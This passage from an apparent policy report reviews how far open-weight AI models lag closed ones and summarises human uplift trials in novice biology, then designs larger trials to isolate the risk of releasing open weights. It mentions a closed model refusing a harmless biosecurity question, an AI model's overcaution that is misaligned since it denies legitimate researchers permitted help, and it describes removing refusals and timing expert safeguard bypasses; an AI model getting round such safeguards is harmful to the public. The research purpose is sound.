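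If open models lag by 5.7 months and the length of task that models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months, closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every two months, closed models could handle tasks four times as long with a lag of only four months, so the gap in ability would have doubled despite the shorter lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

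Sudden advances make the lag even harder to estimate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its finding of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat them. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, five points more than GLM-5.3, and six months after it appeared, no open model on the index had matched it. An estimate that counts only the abilities open models have already matched leaves out those that are taking them longest to reach.

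### No comparable figure for biology

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measured lags in cyber operations, general ability and harmless skills, but none specific to dangerous biology. The closest result is SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind, which is too imprecise to show how long a government would have to prepare.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. FrontierScience, one of CAISI's general tests, covers biology, physics and chemistry, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model could help someone with dangerous laboratory work.

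OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give a rough minimum for the lag. Even after retraining, gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of the main biology tests. Since o3 was nearly four months older, gpt-oss trailed closed models by more than that on those tests. To measure the actual lag, testers would have to give the same questions to older closed models until they found one that gpt-oss could match.

### Danger, use and preparation

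The length of the lag doesn't show how dangerous open models are. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at understanding furniture assembly from photographs, much the same as the lag it found for cyber operations. A short lag is harmless if neither the closed model nor the open one can do serious damage. But an open model can be dangerous however far it trails the newest closed model, if the older closed model it matches was already dangerous.

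The lag between closed and open-weight models also doesn't show whether attackers will use the new model. Evidence of actual use has to come from investigations of real attacks.

It is equally uncertain whether defenders use the time they have. AISI said the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence, but AISI's analysis did not examine how many had done so. Months of warning also help little if fixes reach users slowly. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox depended on that delay, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that each attack cost only about $1,000 in computing.

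### What a better measure would need

Testers could choose a few abilities whose consequences they understand, such as completing a whole network attack in at least half of attempts, and record when the first closed model and the first open model achieved each one. If no open model had done so yet, they would report the time since the closed model did as the minimum lag. These lags would be more useful to a government than the date on which two average scores matched.

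The tasks should be private, and testers should choose them before seeing any results. Testers should also put equal effort into drawing out each model's ability, by removing refusals from all the models and giving each the same tools, specialist training and chances to retry. Outside testers would need the closed developers' help with this, because they can't freely retrain those models.

Testing models with equal effort can mean giving them equal tokens or equal money, and the results may differ. At the prices AISI used, $85 buys one long attempt with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testers should report success both at the same number of tokens and at the same cost. A separate test with the closed model's safeguards switched on would show how much protection the public has until open-weight models catch up.

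Cyber ranges also need defenders, which The Last Ones lacks. People or software could watch the simulated network, block suspicious activity and shut out an intruder who sets off too many alarms. A cheap model that succeeds only after dozens of noisy attempts would probably do much worse there. Testers could also have one group of defenders prepare with the best closed model for the length of the lag and a second group prepare without it, then attack both networks with the open model that has caught up. The difference in damage would be a direct estimate of how much the lag helps defenders who use it to prepare.

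## Do AI models help novices with dangerous biology?

In 2024 the NTIA wrote that no AI model gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did, but it had few experiments to go on. RAND and OpenAI had published two of the first that January, and both tested planning and information-gathering on paper, with no laboratory work. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but chance could explain both differences. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, while OpenAI supplied research versions with weaker safeguards.

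### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a laboratory trial to test whether AI models help novices with biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

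The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods to use and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone, could repeat each task as often as they liked, and could not ask anyone for technical help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

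The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen questions and answers. Everyone worked on five proxy tasks that together drew on the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Three tasks formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and getting cells to produce the virus. A warm-up task tested whether people could handle tiny volumes of liquid accurately, and the fifth tested whether they could measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

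| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without them.

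The clearest difference was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, favouring the group with models, about 6 per cent of the time. That is slightly above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. This gap was wider and statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

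Models seem to have helped people get further with tasks they never finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the last step of DNA assembly.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five in a single statistical analysis. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated this ratio:

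*success ratio = success rate with models ÷ success rate with the internet only*

The best estimate was that novices were 1.42 times as likely to complete a task with models as with the internet only, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 per cent of novices can do a task with the internet only, the best estimate is that about 14 per cent can do it with models, but anything from 7 to 26 per cent is plausible. The estimated probability that models helped at all was 85.5 per cent.

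### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial leaves open whether models make a difference. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The trial also had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would finish the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is just inside the trial's interval for the core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was, and probably wrong about how much models would help. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers was a senior author on the trial, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

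Even if the 1.4-fold gain is real, it would not show that models enable a novice to make a biological weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants did the tasks separately, so nobody had to use their own product from one stage in the next. The DNA assembly was also simpler than it often is in practice, and Active Site considers the virus in the trial easier to make than influenza.

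Other features of the trial could make models look less useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants had 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home and could not work with anyone else. A determined person could spend a year on the project and learn to use the models well.

Five people succeeded with only the internet, so some novices can learn these skills in eight weeks without AI. Any danger this implies exists with or without open-weight models and is therefore part of the baseline risk.

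### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Models made a much bigger difference when novices worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with the internet only. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, either with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

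Models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds:

*odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure*

A 5 per cent chance of success is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or a success rate of about 18 per cent, so novices with models were right roughly three and a half times as often as those without.

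On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet only and 28 per cent with models. Expert virologists without models scored 22 per cent. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The comparison somewhat favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

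In one study, AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Many of the novices evidently did not know how to get the best from the models or when to trust them, so the study may underestimate what a more skilful user could achieve.

The models gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where people without them scored 58 per cent and people with them 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for the method. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from help with finding information. However, only about 15 people attempted this problem.

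### Why novices gained less in the laboratory

Both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the Scale AI study's interval, converted roughly into a ratio of success rates, is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

One reason is that a laboratory task depends on a series of decisions, while a test question needs only an answer. If a task requires ten separate decisions and a model gives the right advice 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting good advice on all ten is about 35 per cent. An expert would catch some of the mistakes, but a novice may not notice them until the experiment fails. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible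 but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Novices also have to ask the right questions. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

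Biologists disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that it is the main obstacle, so written advice is of limited help. For example, she says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to succeed at pipetting, the standard way of moving small amounts of liquid. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that people can learn such basic techniques within weeks, even without a supervisor. They argue that only the expert judgement needed for unfamiliar problems takes years to develop, and that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

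The Active Site results support Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. Without AI, 78 per cent of the novices passed the pipetting task and 55 per cent succeeded at cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be much harder. But fewer than one in five succeeded at any of the three later tasks.

Bad advice from the models partly explains why they didn't uplift novices in DNA assembly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, a step that needs no manual skill.

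Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. According to their notebooks, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones. Since only 12 of the 56 succeeded, that count made it look as though most had failed at the lab work.

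| | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The 41 per cent figure is an upper estimate, since people with a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the new count suggests that much of the novices' failure came from decisions they made at a computer rather than from poor laboratory technique. In 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a similar weakness in AI models, which could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

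This matters for predicting later results because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than novices can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They suggest that future trials could find more uplift, which is reasonable, but they tested the newer models' advice without having novices act on it.

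SecureBio, where several of these researchers work, also helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test and took part in the Scale AI study. Much of the more worrying evidence therefore comes from one organisation, although AISI has independently found similar results.

Better tests of models could also narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday work because they use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. A model that does well on messy data is more likely to help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, but only a trial with people can confirm that it does.

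### Trials by governments and AI developers

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI checked its scoring by testing some model-written instructions in a laboratory. The result is close to the 4.16 in the Scale AI study, so the evidence is now fairly consistent that models help novices with written tasks of this kind. The NTIA's statement that models helped no more than the internet no longer holds for such tasks.

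AISI has also run its own laboratory studies, and reported that novices can succeed at difficult tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so the public cannot tell how much the model contributed. The link between heavier use and success is also weak evidence that models help, because keen participants may both use the model more and work harder. In the Active Site trial, people who used models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

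The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a smaller trial in 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The group with o1 did somewhat better, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Anthropic has published more results than any other developer. In its early trials, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, people with a Claude model did notably better, which was part of why Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But even the best plan from the 2025 trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

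Later Anthropic trials involved people with doctorates in biology. In a virus reconstruction exercise on paper, those with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with models averaged 64 per cent of the marks for their plans, compared with 37 per cent for experts without models. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

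These trials have two weaknesses: Anthropic was testing its own products, and results are hard to compare between companies because each developer uses its own tasks and scoring methods. But the gains among experts matter. A model that barely helps beginners in a laboratory might still help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and can recognise bad advice that would mislead a novice.

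No large laboratory trial with experts appears to have been published, and METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is original research. None of these studies covers chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Did anyone test an open-weight model?

Almost all the published results come from closed models. The table shows which models people used in each study.

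| Study | Task | Models | Open-weight model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans on paper | Two unnamed models | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers | GPT-4 | No |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Laboratory work | o1 | No |
| Active Site trial (Hong and colleagues) | Laboratory work | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models | No |
| Scale AI and SecureBio study (Zhang and colleagues) | Problems at a computer | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | None of the five named |
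| AISI, protocol study | Written instructions | Unnamed leading models | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Plans on paper | Claude models | No |

Active Site blocked models from all but three companies. Meta said it had assessed whether its open-weight Llama 4 would help attackers, but published no results.

Trials of closed models can partly make up for the lack of direct tests of open models. If an open model can match the closed models used in a trial, the trial's results are a reasonable first estimate of how much the open model would help similar people, because the same advice should help a novice equally, whoever controls the weights.

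In one respect, the Active Site trial's results apply better to open models than to closed ones. The trial used no safety classifiers, and its tasks were harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse. Someone with an altered open model would face similarly few restrictions, unlike an attacker using a well-protected closed model.

### Have open models reached the level of the trials?

Some evidence suggests that open models were already close to closed models in capability when the trial began. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. Two of the closed models in the trial, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.8 and 37.6 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because many questions include images and R1 can read only text. That limitation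 would also have mattered in the laboratory, where 60 per cent of the participants with access to models uploaded pictures.

By spring 2026, CAISI had rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal in general ability to GPT-5, which participants in the Active Site trial received in the sixth or seventh week. The trial found a modest gain on a typical task, with a wide margin of error. That result is the best available estimate of how much DeepSeek V4 Pro would help a novice, although the two models might not give equally good laboratory advice.

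The trial offers little reassurance about a newer open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, well above o3's score the year before. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, so it probably gives much better advice than any model the novices used in 2025.

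A small comparison from September hints that open-weight models have become good at molecular biology. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a technique for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each earned 85 per cent at their highest effort setting, and Claude Opus 5 earned 75 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer this harmless question on biosecurity grounds.

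The example involved only one question and one grader, and Kimi K3 scored only 75 per cent at the lower setting that Opus 5 had used. It shows that open models can give expert-quality answers to some biological questions, but not that they match closed models across biology. It also shows a drawback of strict safeguards, since a researcher with a legitimate question may turn to an open model instead.

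### What the results leave out for open weights

People can change an open model in ways that no trial has tested, for example by training it on more biology, connecting it to specialised tools or building an easier interface for beginners. For this reason, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Participants in the Active Site trial already had web access and models without safety classifiers. Further training might therefore have added little to mid-2025 models, but the same may not be true of later ones.

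All the trials also compared models with the internet, which addresses only one of the NTIA's three conditions. None measured how much an open model adds to the help people can already get from closed models.

The Scale AI study suggests that in 2025 people could get that help easily. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards did little to reduce misuse. If so, an equally capable open model would have added little danger at the time. But the figure comes from participants' written responses, and someone who didn't mention a problem may never have asked for anything a model would refuse.

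At least some closed models have also become better protected since then. AISI needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later. Its testers were experts, and it expected novices to need far longer. As safeguards on closed models improve, the same uplift result implies a larger marginal risk from open-weight models.

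METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, and accepts that some models will come out before anyone has tested them this way. It notes that the plan does not work for irreversible releases, including open weights.

Trials of closed models could still give early warning about open ones, but to inform decisions about open weights, they would have to start soon after a more capable closed model appears and report before an open one catches up. A team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. That delay alone is about as long as many estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, so an open model could reach the level tested before anyone knew the result. METR thinks experienced teams could work faster.

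## How would a trial isolate the effect of open weights?

To measure what releasing a new open-weight model adds, a trial would have to compare that model with older open models, closed models and the internet. This would require four groups of participants, and many more people than the 153 in the Active Site trial.

### Four groups on the same tasks

The organisers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups. Everyone would do the same harmless tasks and could search the internet, with AI answers blocked.

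1. The internet group has no AI model.
2. The older-open group has the most capable open-weight model already public.
3. The new-open group has the open-weight model whose release is under consideration.
4. The closed group has closed models as ordinary customers get them, with the safeguards on.

The organisers would remove the refusals from both open models, since an attacker could do the same, and give both the same further training. They would run the altered models on their own secured computers so that no participant could take a copy.

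| Groups compared | What the difference in success measures |
|---|---|
| New-open and internet | Help added over other technology |
| New-open and older-open | Help added over earlier releases |
| New-open and closed | Help added over closed models |
| Older-open and internet | Help that nobody can now withdraw |
| Closed and internet | Help that closed models give despite their safeguards |

In an invented example, 5 per cent of the internet group succeed, 8 per cent of the closed group, 13 per cent of the older-open group and 14 per cent of the new-open group. The new model raises the success rate by 9 percentage points over the internet and 6 over closed models. Withholding it would lower the rate by only 1 point, because people could still use the older open model, which is already public and adds 5 points over closed models.

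A simpler trial would give two groups every tool already available, including closed models and older open ones, and give only one of them the new open model as well. This would measure the effect of the release directly. But the result would apply to attackers only if participants chose their tools as attackers do, and volunteers in a lawful experiment have no reason to avoid a service that might report them. With four groups, analysts can combine the results later under different assumptions about which tools attackers prefer.

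The group using closed models is the hardest to set up. Safeguards on closed models are unlikely to block harmless tasks, so the trial would miss the protection they give against dangerous ones. Developers could fix this by adjusting their filters for the trial to treat the harmless organism as dangerous. Participants would then face the same refusals and account closures as an attacker, and could try to get around them. They should also be able to choose among several closed services, since an attacker would pick the most helpful one.

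Closed models can also change during a trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, had noticed a closed model refusing far more requests than before, apparently after an update. If some participants use the model before such a change and others after it, the trial is testing two versions of the model. With an open model, the organisers can avoid this by using the same weights throughout.

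Participants may also cheat. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, although excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions. Cheating matters more when a trial compares two similar models, because a little secret use could hide a small difference. The practitioners suggested monitoring, separate sessions for each group, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules. Cash prizes for success would make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but would also give them more reason to cheat.

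### How many people?

Few novices complete difficult laboratory work, so a trial needs many participants before anyone can distinguish a real difference from luck. If the success rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is:

*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive, in either direction, at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 per cent power). The part in square brackets reflects how much results vary by chance. The last part, the squared difference between the two rates, has the greatest influence because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

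In the Active Site trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent would require about 317 people per group, but the trial had 76 and 77. The required size is the sum of the two variances (0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762) divided by the squared difference between the two rates (0.00436), then multiplied by 7.84, the standard factor for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level.

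| Success rates to tell apart | Origin of the figures | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | Active Site's planning assumption | 66 |
| 12% and 27% | Predictions by experts and forecasters | 106 |
| 55.3% and 68.8% | Active Site's cell culture results | 199 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | A doubling of the internet group's actual rate | 317 |
| 10% and 12% | A small gain over an older open model (invented) | 3,800 |

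The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to succeed than did. Based on pilot simulations, they aimed for about 75 people per group, to give a one-sided test for improvement 90 per cent power. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots in future to get a realistic success rate before setting the trial's size.

The last row is the most important for open weights because a new open model may be only slightly better than the one before. Detecting a gain of two percentage points in all four groups would take more than 15,000 people, which is unrealistic for a laboratory trial.

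Even the trial that looks for a doubling needs 1,268 people in four groups, and guarding against false positives would increase that number. Comparing the new model with three alternatives creates three chances of a false positive. If the organisers correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent limit by three, they need about 424 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an even stricter limit of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. That limit would require about 539 people per group. The organisers could reduce the total slightly by making the new-open group about 1.7 times as large as each of the others, since it appears in all three main comparisons.

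METR put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 1,268 participants would cost nearly $16 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed. METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can manage the logistics, a bigger obstacle than money.

### Learning more from each participant

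A trial can be smaller if it records how far people got as well as whether they finished, because this uses information from everyone. Using a statistical model for ordered steps, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further. But an attacker who completes most of the steps still has no weapon. The steps also have to be scored correctly, and Active Site at first counted too many DNA assembly plans as workable.

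Analysts can also pool the results of several tasks. On the core tasks alone, people with models in the Active Site trial were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62). When Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together, the estimate for the core tasks became 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Pooling made the estimate much more precise and changed it from a slight disadvantage to a slight advantage. That change depends on the assumption that models have broadly similar effects on different tasks, so organisers should commit to the method before they see any results.

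Each person can also take part more than once, using different tools for two tasks of equal difficulty. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between skilled and unskilled participants. As an approximation:

*people needed = people needed with two separate groups × (1 − correlation) ÷ 2*

The correlation measures how well a person's result on one task predicts their result on the other. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between cell culture and virus production when planning their trial. At that correlation, a comparison that needs 398 people in two groups would need about 120 if each person did one task with each tool. Half should start with one tool and half with the other, because people improve with practice. The method works badly if people learn a skill from a model in the first task and then use it in the second.

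A trial can also have expert judges score participants' work instead of marking it pass or fail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used a search engine, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and additional judges reviewed plans whose scores were far apart.

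Amazon defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although the judges rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Good advice from a model therefore did not reliably lead to much better plans.

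Nobody in the revision test revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. After the radiological result, Amazon gave the model further safety training and strengthened the filters around it, and the model then passed a second test. For an open-weight release, a model would have to pass with its refusals removed and no filters.

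A trial can set an upper limit on how much a model helps, rather than test whether it helps at all. If 10 per cent of people succeed with either model, a trial with about 141 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an improvement of 10 percentage points or more. Ruling out 5 points would take about 564 people per group, and ruling out 2 would take about 3,500. This approach therefore works well for checking whether a release would make a large difference. It can't prove that the difference is zero, and someone has to decide beforehand how large an effect would be unacceptable.

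Very small trials are better suited to showing how people use a model and where they go wrong. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, who ran the ten-person Los Alamos trial, favour detailed description over formal significance tests in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Description can explain a null result, as the Active Site notebooks did, but deciding whether to release weights also requires an estimate of the effect's size.

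### Novices or experts?

Some critics argue that trials with novices test the wrong group. A better model is likely to help trained biologists first, since they can recognise its mistakes. If governments wait until a novice succeeds, experts may already have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

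One reply is that novices far outnumber biologists. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out such an attack. A country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, but a profession of 200,000 biologists would contain 0.2 on average. A biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible if novices almost never succeed, as the low completion rates in the Active Site trial suggest. The calculation also assumes that the wish to attack is equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is.

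Novices are also a more practical group to test because they are easier to define. Active Site could define a novice by a simple limit on laboratory experience, while "expert" covers both a recent graduate and a professor with decades of practice. Having experts do matched tasks with different tools would reduce this problem, but METR expects that trials in which teams of experts do original weapons-related research would need much closer oversight.

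The effect of open weights may also differ between novices and experts. Experts are better able to retrain an open model on specialist data, which would increase the effect. But they may also have a legitimate reason to use a closed model for sensitive biology, and so a better chance of getting help from it, which would reduce the effect. A result from novices therefore can't establish the effect for experts.

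The most useful participants to add would be people with skills between those of novices and senior scientists, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience but no training in virology. They are easier to recruit than senior scientists and less likely than novices to fail for lack of basic technique. Organisers should randomise novices and graduates separately, and recruit enough of each to report separate results.

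Participants' skill with AI also matters. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used AI may gain little from it at first and much more after six months' practice. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training, yet many participants never sent the models a picture. Longer training, with examples from laboratory work, would come closer to what a determined attacker could learn, but the trial would then measure more than most people could achieve today. The organisers could randomly assign half of each group to the longer training and compare their results with those of the other half.

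Testing teams instead of individuals would be more realistic for some threats, since attackers can divide the work, but it would need more people. Teammates share what they learn, so each team counts as one result. If a comparison needs 317 results per group, a trial with teams of three would need 951 people per group.

### Which tasks?

Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so a trial must use proxy tasks. Active Site deliberately kept its tasks separate so that they did not combine into a dangerous process. Any set of tasks covers only some of the routes an attacker might take. A practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

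A trial could test more routes at lower cost by separating the planning from the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two largest novice trials, proposes an experiment in which a novice uses AI to design a procedure and an automated laboratory or trained staff carry it out. In a four-group version, technicians would carry out every group's instructions on a harmless organism without knowing which model the group had used.

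Having the same technicians carry out every participant's plan would measure more precisely how much a model helps with planning, because differences in participants' manual skill would no longer affect the results. This design would also represent an attacker who can pay somebody else to do the work, but it would overstate the danger from someone who has to work alone.

### Making the result trustworthy

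The organisers should register their main comparison and method of analysis before they start. Active Site did so, which lets outsiders see what changed later. After the last session, it lowered the pass mark for virus production because the small volumes of material it had supplied made the original mark too hard to reach. The people who changed the mark did not yet know which group had done better. Without a public record, readers might suspect they chose the new mark to suit the result.

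The people who judge the results should not know which group produced them. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators with no other role in the research collected the samples, shuffled the groups' samples together and passed them on under code numbers. The participants inevitably knew whether they had an AI model, so their expectations may have affected how hard they worked.

A four-group trial can partly prevent participants' expectations from biasing the results. If all the AI models appear in the same plain chat window, people in the two open-model groups need not know whether they have the new release or the older one. Expectations should then affect both groups equally, so comparing them should be less biased than any comparison with the internet group. Participants in the closed-model group would probably guess which group they were in from the model's refusals.

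Publication also needs care, because a report that identified the most useful altered model, with the prompts and training that made it so, would help attackers. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which the public sees enough to interpret the result and vetted researchers see more. Active Site needed approval to publish from an advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. If a trial might influence whether a company can release a model, that company should not be represented on such a board.

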